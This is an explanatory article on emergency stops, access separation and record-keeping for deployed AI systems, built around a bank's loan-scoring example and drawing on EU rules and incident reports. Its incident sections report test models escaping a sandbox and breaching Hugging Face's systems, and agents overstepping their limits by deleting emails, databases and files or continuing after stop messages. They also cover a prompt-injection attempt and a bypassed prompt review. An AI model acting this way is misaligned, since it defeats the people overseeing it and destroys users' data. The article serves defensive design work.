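# Separate administrative controls for deployed AI systems: emergency stop, restricted access and impact assessment records

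## What is a separate administrative interface for an AI system?

An administrative interface is the set of screens, accounts, programs and network paths that an organisation uses to control an AI system. The people who use it decide whether the system runs, which version is in service, what data it may access and who else may change any of this. A much larger group of staff and customers uses the user interface, such as a chat window, a web form or another program, to give the system tasks and receive results. The administrative interface is separate to the extent that someone who can reach the user interface cannot get from there to the controls.

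The administrative side has three functions. The first is stopping or limiting the system. An emergency stop quickly ends or suspends its activity when harm is happening or imminent, while milder measures include slowing it down or switching off a single capability. The second is restricting access, which means deciding who may use or change the system and cancelling the credentials (passwords, keys and similar proofs of identity) of anyone who should no longer have them. The third is keeping records, including logs of what the system did and what staff did to it, and documents such as the impact assessment, a written analysis of whom the system may affect, how it may harm them and what the organisation will do about it.

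Business software has had administrator pages for decades, but an AI agent may be able to use those pages itself. An agent is a program in which a model chooses and carries out actions on its own. It can open web pages, run commands and use passwords, so it can operate any control that its account can reach. The administrative interface therefore has to be inaccessible to the AI system as well as to its users.

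### Provider, deployer, operator and user

Two of these names, provider and deployer, come from the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. A company that builds a system for its own use is both a provider and a deployer.

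"Operator" is more ambiguous. To an engineer, the operator is the person at the controls. CNIL, the French data protection authority, uses the word that way in its checklist *Using an AI system in production* (2022), where it asks whether a human operator can change a decision by hand or stop the system, for instance by cutting off access to a chatbot that has drifted. From here on, an operator is a person authorised to run and supervise the system day to day. Article 3(8) of the AI Act defines the word much more broadly, to cover providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. According to *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025), manufacturers are included to cover AI systems built into other products. A provision of the Act about "operators" therefore concerns businesses and public bodies, and usually not the employee on shift.

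A user is someone who gives the system work and reads its output. *Actors*, from the Austrian regulator RTR, points out that neither these users nor the people affected by the system's decisions are operators under the Act. The Commission's original proposal, in Digital Policy Alert's copy of *TITLE I*, listed "user" among the operators where the final Act has "deployer", so an early commentary on the "obligations of users" is about organisations.

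### The example: a bank that scores loan applications

Suppose a bank in the EU uses an AI system to handle applications for consumer loans and mortgages. The bank bought the system from a software company, so the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A scoring model gives each applicant a creditworthiness score, and a loan officer sees this score when deciding on the application. An AI agent writes to applicants when a document is missing, reads their replies and updates their records in the bank's database.

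Scoring of this kind is a high-risk use under the AI Act, so the Act's stricter duties apply. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives almost exactly this case as an example. The agent is harder to classify. The same page places an assistant that only helps applicants complete their forms outside the high-risk category, if it takes no part in the scoring. But the bank's agent also changes records, and if the scoring model reads those records, it is difficult to argue that the agent takes no part. A cautious bank would treat the agent and the scoring model as one high-risk system.

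| Who | Where they work | What they need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officers (the users) | User interface | Submit applications, read scores, decide against a score |
| Applicants | Messages and web forms | Send documents, answer the agent, reach a human |
| The AI agent | Its own account, on the user side | Read applications, send messages, change certain fields in the records |
| Operators | Administrative interface | Watch the system, pause the agent, stop the scoring |
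| System administrators | Administrative interface | Grant and cancel accounts, change settings, install new versions |
| Change approvers | Administrative interface | Accept or refuse changes that others propose |
| Risk and compliance staff | Administrative interface, records only | Write and update the impact assessment, answer the regulator |
| Auditors | Administrative interface, reading only | Inspect logs and records |
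| The provider's engineers | Administrative interface, for a limited time | Repair faults, deliver updates |

The agent has its own row because, like any other user, it has an account on the bank's other computers, with permissions that somebody chose. The change approvers have a row because the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), which sets out security rules for banks and other financial firms, requires firms to keep the people who approve a change independent of those who request it and carry it out. In a small bank, one person may still hold several of the roles in the table, handling loans in the morning and supervising the agent in the afternoon.

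### Degrees of separation

The weakest arrangement is a separate page inside the same application. Loan officers see the scoring screen, and operators also see a menu that leads to the pause button. This prevents accidental use and deters curious users, particularly if the bank removes the administrative options from ordinary users' screens instead of greying them out. But the page and the rest of the application share a login, a server and a network, and a flaw in any of them can expose the controls.

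With a separate account for each job, the bank employee reads email and opens applicants' attachments from an account that cannot reconfigure anything, and the logs show which job the employee was doing. For financial firms, the delegated regulation requires dedicated administrative accounts "where possible". The EU's Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, which covers cloud, data-centre and managed service providers, among others, is stricter. Under it, administrative accounts must be used only for administration and may connect only to administration systems.

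Two accounts protect little if the same password opens both, so the implementing regulation also demands separate credentials for administrative access. AI developers already sell their services this way. A business customer's programs reach a model with a key, a long secret string, and managing the customer's organisation takes a different one:

- Anthropic's *Admin API* page describes a special administrative key that only members with the admin role can create.
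- OpenAI's *Admin APIs* page states that its administrative keys do not work for anything except administration, and OpenAI's *Managing Admin keys in Admin Console* adds that a workspace administrator's key gives no access to running the model.
- Mistral AI's *Admin API* page makes the promise in the other direction: a user's standard key never grants administrative access.

For the bank's agent, Mistral's direction is the one that matters, because the agent needs an ordinary key to call its model and the bank needs to know what else that key gives access to. Separate keys do not always mean separate accounts. In Anthropic's list of roles, an administrator can do everything a user or developer can and also manage users, so a customer that wants two identities per person has to create them itself. These keys govern only the customer's dealings with the AI developer, so the bank must also separate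 administrative access from ordinary access for its own database and agent.

If the controls accept commands only from devices on a separate administrative network, a thief who has an operator's credentials and a loan officer's laptop still cannot reach them. The delegated regulation tells financial firms to provide for "a separate and dedicated network for the administration of ICT assets", where ICT assets are, roughly, a firm's hardware and software. A bank asked the European supervisory authorities whether a virtual network, meaning a partition that shares its cables and switches with ordinary traffic, would be enough. EBA's *Question ID 2024_7178* answers that firms may choose logical or physical separation according to their risks, but that a virtual network alone may not be enough and a firm choosing one should at least consider additional controls such as a firewall. A second answer,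 EIOPA's *DORA 242*, interprets "administration" to include automated activities as well as manual ones. On that reading, a script that pauses the bank's agent whenever complaints jump also belongs on the administrative network.

With separate hardware, the controls run on machines that do nothing else. If the AI system crashes its server, uses up the server's memory or is taken over by an intruder, the stop control still works, as long as it acts on something outside that server. The implementing regulation forbids using administration systems for other purposes, but it requires only logical separation from other software, so dedicated machines exceed the requirement.

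The power supply and the network cable are at the far end of this scale, and they may belong to someone else. In *AI Kill Switches*, a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues (2026) call whoever has technical control of a stopping point its "intervention owner", and note that this need not be the developer or owner of the technology. For example, a bank that rents space in a data centre cannot cut the power itself, so it needs a contract with the operator and a telephone number that someone answers at night.

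An organisation can have a higher degree of separation without having the lower ones. For example, a bank that runs a dedicated administrative network but lets six people share one password on it has the fourth degree and lacks the second. Each layer of separation also adds a step between an operator and the stop button, so more separation is not always better.

### Where the idea comes from

The stop control comes from heavy industry. According to Ji and colleagues, refineries and chemical plants have emergency shutdown systems as standard equipment, with safety instrumented systems that halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. Politicians now favour the term "kill switch" for the same kind of device in AI.

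The separation comes from computer security. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards institute, contains a control called SC-2 that consists of one instruction, to separate user functionality from system management functionality. The wording in an earlier edition, which Open Security Architecture preserves, is nearly identical and gives the example of separating public web pages from database management. That edition prescribed the control for moderate- and high-impact systems but not for low-impact ones.

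These two traditions have conflicting aims. Factories put emergency stops within reach of anyone close to the danger, whereas security engineers want as few people as possible to reach the management functions. An administrative interface for AI has both aims, and much of the difficulty in designing one is making the stop easy for the right people to reach while keeping everything else hard to reach.

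### Does any AI law name such an interface?

The provisions of the AI Act where one would expect a definition of a separate administrative interface do not contain one. Article 3 has 68 definitions, none of them of an interface. Article 14, on human oversight, comes closest. The European Commission's *Article 14* page mentions "human-machine interface tools" and a "stop" button or similar procedure, but does not specify whether the button should be out of reach of users and the AI. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must have competent and trained people oversee the system, suspend its use when it may present a risk, and keep logs for at least six months. Deployers are free to decide how to organise this.

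The main American proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), is similar. Introduced on 23 July 2026, the bill would make large AI companies maintain "a technical capability" to stop a model, cut off users and shut the technology down. It refers to the "operator" of a technology without defining the word. Neither text specifies a separate interface for the functions it requires, though other AI statutes may be more specific.

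The requirement for separation comes from cybersecurity law and sector-specific rules, which were written for computer systems in general and apply to AI because AI is software. The bank's duties are therefore spread over several laws and regulations. The AI Act requires that somebody be able to stop the scoring system, and the financial rules require a separate network for administering it. If the provider hosts the system in its own cloud, the implementing regulation may bind the provider as well. Article 26 of the AI Act lets banks meet its monitoring duty by following the governance rules of financial services law, and it requires them to keep the system's logs with the records those rules already demand.

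The texts also apply from different dates. The financial rules are already in force. The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The *Article 26* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows the new date for deployers. Until then, the bank is legally required to separate the administration of its scoring system, but the AI Act does not require it to have a stop button on that system.

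## What must the interface protect against?

The bank has reasons to build these controls before December 2027, whatever the AI Act requires. Seven dangers matter most, and nearly all have documented cases, mostly from 2025 and 2026. The causes are often mundane, such as an old password or a key that gave access to far more than its owner realised.

### Harm that nobody stops in time

According to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code allegedly deleted a developer's files at that rate, an average of about 466 a second. If the rate was even, a developer who pressed a stop button after half a minute would still have lost about 14,000 files. A better button would have helped less than an automatic limit, such as a rule that suspends any program once it has deleted a hundred files in a minute. The same problem arose in the stock market in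 2012 with the broker Knight Capital's runaway trading program.

Other harm unfolds slowly enough for people to step in. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent that reached the internet from a training sandbox, an isolated computer for running a model's actions. Over two and a half hours, the speed of the stop button hardly matters, but someone has to notice what is happening and have the authority to end it.

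### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, weeks after OpenAI saw warning signs, models it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that this happened during internal tests of hacking ability, after the models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring, and gained administrator access to part of its cloud systems.

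Hugging Face found the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an automated system that looks for unusual patterns in security data. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. Three days later an alert led OpenAI's staff to the activity, and on 20 July they connected it to Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped the test runs, quarantined the main model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and delayed other training.

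OpenAI could have stopped the tests much earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent going online without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call let the test continue. After a service failed in early July, a security team repaired it and testing resumed, although the leaders of that response did not understand the significance of what colleagues had seen in May. A rule set in advance might have changed the outcome, such as one that suspends the test after any unexplained outside connection until a senior person has reviewed it. The stop would also have had to work from a place the models could not reach, because by 19 July they had administrator rights over machines that supported their test environments.

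For a bank, this is evidence more about testing than about the products it can buy. OpenAI ran the tests with weaker safeguards than its public products have. The tests asked the models to find and exploit security flaws, and the model that did most of the damage was for internal research only. OpenAI also reports no effect on its customers' data or on its products. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had hacked real systems, also during testing before release. The incident matters to deployers mainly for what it suggests about the future. Bills in the US Congress followed within weeks, and OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. A control that is safe only because the AI system is too weak to attack it may therefore not stay safe for long.

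### A stop that is only a request

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, let an agent work on her email. The agent, OpenClaw, is an open-source program that runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions by chat message. Yue told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger. In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), she explains that its size triggered compaction, an automatic step that condenses the older parts of a conversation when they no longer fit into the model's working memory. Her instruction to wait for approval was lost during compaction.

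When the agent started deleting emails, Yue wrote "Do not do that" from her phone at 6:01 p.m., "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The deletions continued until she ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and killed the processes there (Tom's Hardware, *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*). Accounts of the damage differ. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent trashed or archived hundreds of messages, while Goldman's *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026) reports that the entire inbox was gone. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete.

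Yue's commands failed partly because she never sent the word "stop" by itself. OpenClaw had a stop command that bypassed the model, and a plain "stop" would have triggered it, as readers pointed out to her afterwards. Just after the incident, OpenClaw (2026) added more stop phrases in version 2026.2.24. The program now also accepts exclamation marks and reacts to "stop openclaw", "please stop", stop words in several other languages and the exact message "do not do that". With these changes, at least two of Yue's three commands would work today.

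A list of phrases is still a poor emergency stop, since people in a panic will not remember which ones count. The agent's promise to save her instruction as a permanent rule was an even weaker remedy, because the agent can edit the file that holds the rule. Yue needed a control on her phone that ended the program, or cancelled its access to the mail account, without any model having to interpret a message. The bank's pause button should likewise disable the agent's database account. If the button only sends the agent a message asking it to pause, protecting customers' records depends on a model interpreting that message, as protecting Yue's email did.

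### Outsiders who reach the controls

More than 90% of McDonald's franchisees recruit through McHire, a website where applicants chat with a bot called Olivia, according to Computing's *McDonald’s AI hiring bot exposed 64 million applicants’ details*. Paradox.ai built the site. In June 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry tried to manipulate the bot with prompt injection, slipping instructions to a model inside ordinary text. HotHardware's *Super-Size Security Fail* reports that their attempts failed. The researchers then noticed a login link for Paradox.ai's staff on the same public site.

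The user name and the password were both "123456", as ThaiCERT's *Over 64 Million McDonald’s Job Applications at Risk* (2025) describes, and the account had no second check of identity. It was a test account that Paradox.ai had abandoned in 2019, according to Claremont Graduate University's *IDOR Case Study* (2025). Once inside, the researchers found that changing the number of an application brought up other applicants' data. That put some 64 million applications within reach, with names, email addresses, phone numbers and chats. (The figure counts applications, so the number of people is probably lower.)

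The exposure ended because the researchers told the company. Paradox.ai called it an isolated oversight, although Krebs on Security (2025) reports other recent breaches involving the company's employees in Vietnam. McHire's AI withstood the attack, which succeeded through the administrative login and the numbering flaw. Deleting the unused account, requiring a second login factor or keeping the administrative login off a public website would each have kept Carroll and Curry out. The numbering flaw needed a separate fix, because a server should check on every request whether the account is allowed to see the record.

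With OpenClaw, owners put the controls on the internet themselves. The program has a control page for the browser, which is meant for the machine it runs on. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, from a company that scans the internet, found 21,639 of these pages reachable from outside on 31 January 2026, when the program had been popular for about a week. Most still asked for a token, which works like a password. Later counts are higher and hard to compare:

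| When (2026) | Instances on the internet | Further detail |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Most control pages asked for a token |
| Early February | 40,214 | 23,505 had active control panels |
| 12 February | More than 135,000 | A sharp rise on counts from the same day |
| Late March | More than 500,000 | More than 15,000 open to takeover by known methods |

The early February figures come from the security rating firm SecurityScorecard, as reported by Techzine. Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, gives the next count, and *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that classifies AI agents, cites the last. Some of the growth is real, and some comes from changes in how instances were counted. SecurityScorecard's first search, by page title, found 24,034 instances, and searching for the program's icon gave the higher number.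 A page can also respond without letting strangers in. In the March figures, attackers had a known way into about 3% of the instances.

Sources disagree on why control pages are exposed. SecurityScorecard blames a default setting that accepts connections from any network, but Censys says the default is local only. *ASTELD* mentions faulty container settings, cloud installations and owners who chose to open the page. Whatever the cause, the control page should accept connections only from its own machine until the owner decides otherwise. OpenClaw's documentation already recommends an encrypted tunnel for remote access. But each owner has to make the fix, so exposure like this can last for months.

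### Insiders who change the system without review

Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Much of its behaviour depends on a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer writes and the model receives with every conversation. In February 2025 an employee added an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported, citing posts by xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin, that the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation. Users could read the prompt, and xAI reversed the change once they pointed it out.

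At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone again changed the prompt of the Grok bot that answers posts on the social network X, and the bot began posting public replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI investigated and reversed the change. In a statement that VentureBeat printed, the company admitted that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. It promised to publish Grok's prompts and to add checks to prevent employees from changing them without review.

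The Decoder (2025) noted how closely the explanation resembled the one from February. But in February the employee did not ask, whereas by May xAI had a formal review, which failed because someone could go around it. The fix is to enforce separation of duties in the software itself, so that a new prompt cannot go into service until a second person has approved it.

Staff may overlook prompts because they are a few lines of plain text and can be mistaken for content. At the bank, one sentence telling the agent to send no reminders to applicants from certain districts could discriminate as effectively as a change to the scoring model. Prompt changes therefore need the same approval as new software. Publishing prompts also helps, because users can catch problems, as they did in February, but only after the change has gone live.

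### An agent with rights it does not need

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

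The database was hosted by Railway, a cloud provider. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says nobody had told the agent to delete anything. It was working on an unrelated problem, found a Railway token in a file on the user's machine and treated deletion as a reasonable step. Crane says the token was for routine work on web domains but carried rights over the whole account. Railway did offer narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make clear which kind to choose.

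Railway also had a safeguard that delayed database deletions by 48 hours, but it covered only deletions that people made on the company's dashboard. The agent sent its command through an older programming interface, where deletion was immediate. Railway recovered the data, apparently in full according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), and extended the delay to the older interface.

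A similar but less well-documented case was reported in October 2026. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, reports that an agent deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* adds that the agent had access to the production server and that months of work were lost. If that is right, an account that could read the finished episodes but not delete them would have prevented the loss.

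Excess rights seem to be common. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), a study of reported OpenClaw security failures, assigns 35.3% of the weaknesses it identified to access (logins, permissions and privileges) and 11.7% to how the program executes code. One user connected the agent to Discord and Telegram, then found it sending messages on Instagram. Because people chose what to report, these shares are a rough guide to how often each failure occurs, but they do suggest where the bank should look first. Its agent needs to change a few fields in applicants' records, so its account should not be able to delete a table, and its machine should not hold an administrator's token, which the agent could find.

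### Records that vanish, mislead or come too late

Hugging Face could reconstruct the July break-in because it had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. An AI model read the log, and the staff had a timeline and a list of the affected credentials in hours where they would normally have needed days. (The commercial models they tried first were no use, because safety filters blocked requests full of attack commands. They switched to a model on their own machines.)

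OpenAI was less careful with its evidence. When its security team rebuilt an internal service in early July, it lost the messages that the company's agents had been leaving one another there. Enough evidence survived elsewhere for the company to date the first message to 12 May, but a team can avoid relying on that by copying a damaged system before repairing it. At PocketOS, one command deleted the database and its backups together, and it would also have deleted any log stored with them.

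A complete log can still be misleading if it identifies actors only by account. Axios reports that a model created a new administrator credential in July. In such a log, anything done with a credential like that would look like an administrator's work.

The interface must also protect against records written after the event. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent to explain itself, it wrote a confession listing the safety rules it had broken, and Yue's agent apologised. A model composes such texts afterwards from whatever is in its working memory, so they cannot replace a log that a separate program wrote at the time. People can also backdate records deliberately. If the bank's compliance staff wrote the impact assessment after the first complaint and gave it last year's date, a regulator would have trouble proving it unless the assessment was in storage that timestamps every version and keeps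 the old ones.

### Stopping the system by mistake or out of malice

A stop control can also do damage. An operator who presses it on the bank's live system, thinking it is the test copy, holds up every loan application in progress. A dismissed administrator could do the same deliberately. Well-documented cases of such damage seem to be scarce outside driverless cars, some of which have stalled in traffic. But a stranger who took over an OpenClaw control page could presumably switch the agent off, and whoever got around xAI's review could have disabled Grok as easily as they redirected it.

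OpenClaw's stop phrases involve a small version of this trade-off. The program halts the agent only when a stop phrase is the whole message, so "please stop" works, while a request to stop a newsletter should not trigger it. Looser matching would catch more real emergencies but also interrupt more ordinary work.

Abdelwahab sums up Railway's approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". The safeguards a stop control needs therefore depend largely on what the stop does. If it only suspends the system, keeps unfinished work and allows a restart within minutes, a mistaken press does little harm, and the bank can let one operator use it without approval. Deleting a model or its data should require a delay and a second person's approval. Malicious use is harder to prevent, because a malicious insider may be one of the people who need the button. An immediate alert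 to colleagues and a log entry under the person's name at least limit how long the damage lasts and make it traceable.

### Which control answers which danger

| Danger | Documented case | Control that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody stops the harm in time | 48,000 files in 103 seconds; OpenAI's tests, June and July 2026 | Automatic limits that suspend the system; fixed conditions for stopping; a named person with authority |
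| The stop is a request to the system | Yue's email, February 2026 | Independent stop path that ends the program or revokes its credentials |
| Outsiders reach the controls | McHire, 2025; OpenClaw control pages, 2026 | Separate administrative network; second login factor; removal of unused accounts |
| An insider changes the system without review | Grok, February and May 2025 | Separation of duties that the software enforces, for prompts as well as code |
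| An agent holds rights it does not need | PocketOS, April 2026 | Least privilege; no administrative tokens within the agent's reach; delayed deletion on every route |
| Records vanish, mislead or come too late | OpenAI's rebuilt service, July 2026 | Logs outside the system's reach; copies before repairs; automatic dates and version history |
| Someone stops the system wrongly | Stalled driverless cars | A stop that suspends and is easy to reverse; individual accounts; alerts to colleagues |

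## How does an emergency stop for an AI system work?

An emergency stop interrupts the steps by which a model's text takes effect. A language model on its own only produces text. Before the bank's agent can change an applicant's record, a program has to read that text, treat it as a command and send it to the database with a valid credential. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, points out that this program is conventional software, so conventional measures such as closing an account or cutting a connection will stop it, whatever the model writes. How quickly an emergency stop works and how much else it halts depend on which step it interrupts.

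### Where someone can stop the system

In the Georgetown briefing on kill switches, Feldgoise and colleagues call these places "intervention levels" and note that each level offers narrow and broad measures. A network operator can temporarily block one address or cut off many, and a hardware owner can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. The table lists eight places that matter for the bank, from narrow to broad. The speeds are rough estimates for controls set up beforehand.

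| Place | Who controls it | How fast it acts | What else it halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session (a single conversation or task) | The bank's operator | Seconds, if the agent's program complies | Nothing beyond that applicant's case |
| The agent, with all its sessions | The bank's operator | Seconds | Every conversation with applicants |
| The agent's credentials | The bank's system administrators | Seconds if the database checks each request centrally, otherwise until the credential expires | Any other program that shares the credential |
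| The gateway to other systems | The bank, or the software company that hosts it | Seconds | All traffic through the gateway, unless the rule names one agent |
| The model service | The AI developer, though the bank can cancel its own key | Seconds for a key, perhaps hours for a decision by the developer | Everything else that uses the key, or every customer if the developer withdraws the model |
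| The network | The bank's network team or its internet provider | Seconds to minutes | Other programs on the same machines |
| The chips | The owner of the servers, often a cloud company | Seconds to minutes once the owner acts | Other work on the same servers |
| The data centre | The company that runs the building | Minutes to hours, including the telephone call | Every tenant, possibly including the bank's own database |

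Stopping a session or an agent depends most on the agent's own program, which may comply only in part. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the pause, cancel and timeout functions of six open-source toolkits for building agents. In five of them, pausing an agent so that an operator could consider a request halted only one branch of the work, and an action in a parallel branch went ahead. The sixth had no such approval step, but its other stop functions also had gaps. In tests with live models, actions went ahead when they should have been stopped in 215 of 1,200 runs. The flaw did not appear in a more realistic benchmark, because the models made their changes one at a time. An operator could therefore use a pause function for months before discovering that it does not stop parallel actions.

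Cancelling the agent's credentials takes effect on the systems that receive its requests, so it does not depend on the agent's own program. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes contracts under which revoking one credential also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents to which the first agent has delegated work. The bank would then not have to find each copy.

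But revocation does not reach work that another system has already accepted. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that successfully cancels a task, revokes its credential and sees the agent's process end. The agent had already queued a message and made a reservation with an outside provider, so a worker program elsewhere can still pick up the message and complete the transaction. Shutting down the worker is a poor remedy because it may also be handling valid orders from other programs. At the bank, the equivalent would be a batch of letters that the agent has already sent to a mailing company.

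A gateway is a program meant to handle every request the agent sends to another system. When an operator closes the gateway, it refuses all requests. Khan's gateway blocked every violation in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change. A gateway can only block requests that pass through it, so if the agent also has a forgotten direct connection to the mail server, it can keep writing to applicants after the gateway is closed.

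The AI developer can cut off the model itself at the model service. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of controls on models in use, looks for four procedures: limiting the rate of requests, suspending a customer, retiring a model version and closing the whole platform. It finds that four vendors offer them in part. Anthropic's usage policy, for example, sets out steps from throttling to suspension to termination. The bank can also cancel its own key, but it should first check whether the agent's program switches to a second model when the first stops answering. If it does, the agent will continue to do damage using the second model.

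The owner of a control sometimes has to stop more than anyone wanted because no narrower control exists. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A bank whose agent ran on Fable 5 would have lost that agent the same day.

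For a deployer, shutting down chips or data centres is the last resort. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates how ready such measures are for governments that might want to halt dangerous AI work. It identifies no technological hurdle to restrictions at the data centre, but reports that controls built into chips had no working prototypes. Cutting the power may take down the bank's logs and customer database along with the agent.

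Feldgoise and colleagues list what anyone ordering a stop needs to know: where the incident originates, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that measure and how to reach them, and how to verify the result. The bank can settle much of this in advance by writing down the measure, its owner and a telephone number for each likely fault.

### The graduated response

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) set out a framework for developers of the most capable models, with measures that range between doing nothing and shutting the system down. They expected tests before release to miss some dangers, and others to appear later as users found new ways to extend a model. They took the process (prepare, monitor, act, recover) from computer security and much of the list of measures from earlier work on model evaluation by Shevlane and colleagues.

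The framework has five groups of measures, which let a developer block or admit particular users, cap how often people may use the model, remove a capability, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. The developer can also combine these measures, for instance by keeping emergency services connected while cutting off everyone else. A later text, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), describes the same measures as a spectrum and adds that they need preset thresholds and continuous logging.

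For the bank, the response might have these steps:

- Slow the agent from 30 record changes a minute to five.
- Let it read records and draft messages, but have a loan officer make the changes and send the messages.
- Suspend it and keep its unfinished work.
- Return to the previous version, or have staff take over its tasks.
- Shut it down and keep it out of service until an investigation is over.

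O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for mild measures and a high one for severe measures, which makes sense because slowing the agent after a false alarm costs little. They want automatic triggers where people would be too slow, and manual ones for faults that nobody anticipated when setting the thresholds. One of their fictional scenarios uses both. An automatic rule cuts off most customers when more than 3% of a model's answers draw complaints. Hours later, with the chief executive asleep, the head of the security team shuts the model down completely, as the company's written plan allows. (The next section takes up who may press the stop.)

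An older version used as a fallback may have the same fault. In the same scenario, the company leaves its earlier models switched off until it has tested them. Falling back to people is safer only if people who can do the job are still available. A bank that has reassigned its loan officers may have no one who can assess a mortgage by hand.

Shutting down a model also becomes more disruptive as its use grows. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on either. They worry that companies will hesitate to withdraw a model that is part of thousands of applications. Their framework assumes that the developer controls access to the model, so it does not cover models whose weights anyone can download. If the bank runs such a model on its own servers, the bank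 has to stop it because the developer cannot.

### What machinery standards add

An operator may not have time to choose among five measures. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), better known as ISO 13850, addresses that situation for industrial machines. An emergency stop must respond to a single human action, be available at all times and override every other function, without disabling protections such as the release of trapped people. The design must also let a person decide to press the button without having to consider the effects, so designers have to work out the side effects beforehand. If the bank's operators hesitate because they do not know what the button will do to pending mortgages, the design does not meet this requirement.

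ISO 13850 also requires that an emergency stop hold until someone resets it by hand, and that the reset not restart the machine. Both rules transfer well to software, where a supervising program often restarts anything that crashes and may restart an agent seconds after an operator kills it. The stop must therefore leave a lasting record that the supervising program checks before it restarts anything. ISO 13850 also forbids using the emergency stop as a substitute for other safeguards, so even an agent with a good emergency stop should have only the permissions it needs.

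A companion standard on the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, has three stop categories. They apply to motors and other moving parts, but each has a fairly close equivalent for an agent:

| Category | On a machine | For the bank's agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Immediate removal of power | End the process and revoke its credentials at once, even in the middle of a change |
| 1 | Controlled stop, then removal of power | Let the agent finish or undo the change in hand, then revoke its credentials |
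| 2 | Controlled stop with the power left on | Pause the agent and leave its credentials valid |

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996), the first edition of ISO 13850, accepted only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, and both end with the power off. By that standard, a pause that leaves the agent's credentials valid is useful for maintenance but is not an emergency stop. Category 1 probably suits the bank best, provided that something outside the agent revokes its credentials within, say, five seconds, even if the agent has not finished its change.

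### Safe states and half-finished actions

The effectiveness of an emergency stop depends on the state in which it leaves the system. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (TS 8200, 2024), a specification on the controllability of AI systems, defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. It classes uncertain states as unsafe. If the bank does not know whether its agent is still writing to applicants, it should therefore assume that the agent is still doing so.

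Whether an abrupt stop is safe depends on the system. Stopping an escalator ordinarily makes its riders safer. A refinery, however, holds material under heat and pressure. Perez explains that cutting the power without accounting for this can cause the release the stop was meant to prevent, so trained staff and automatic systems shut the plant down in a fixed order. A driverless car that simply stops may block traffic.

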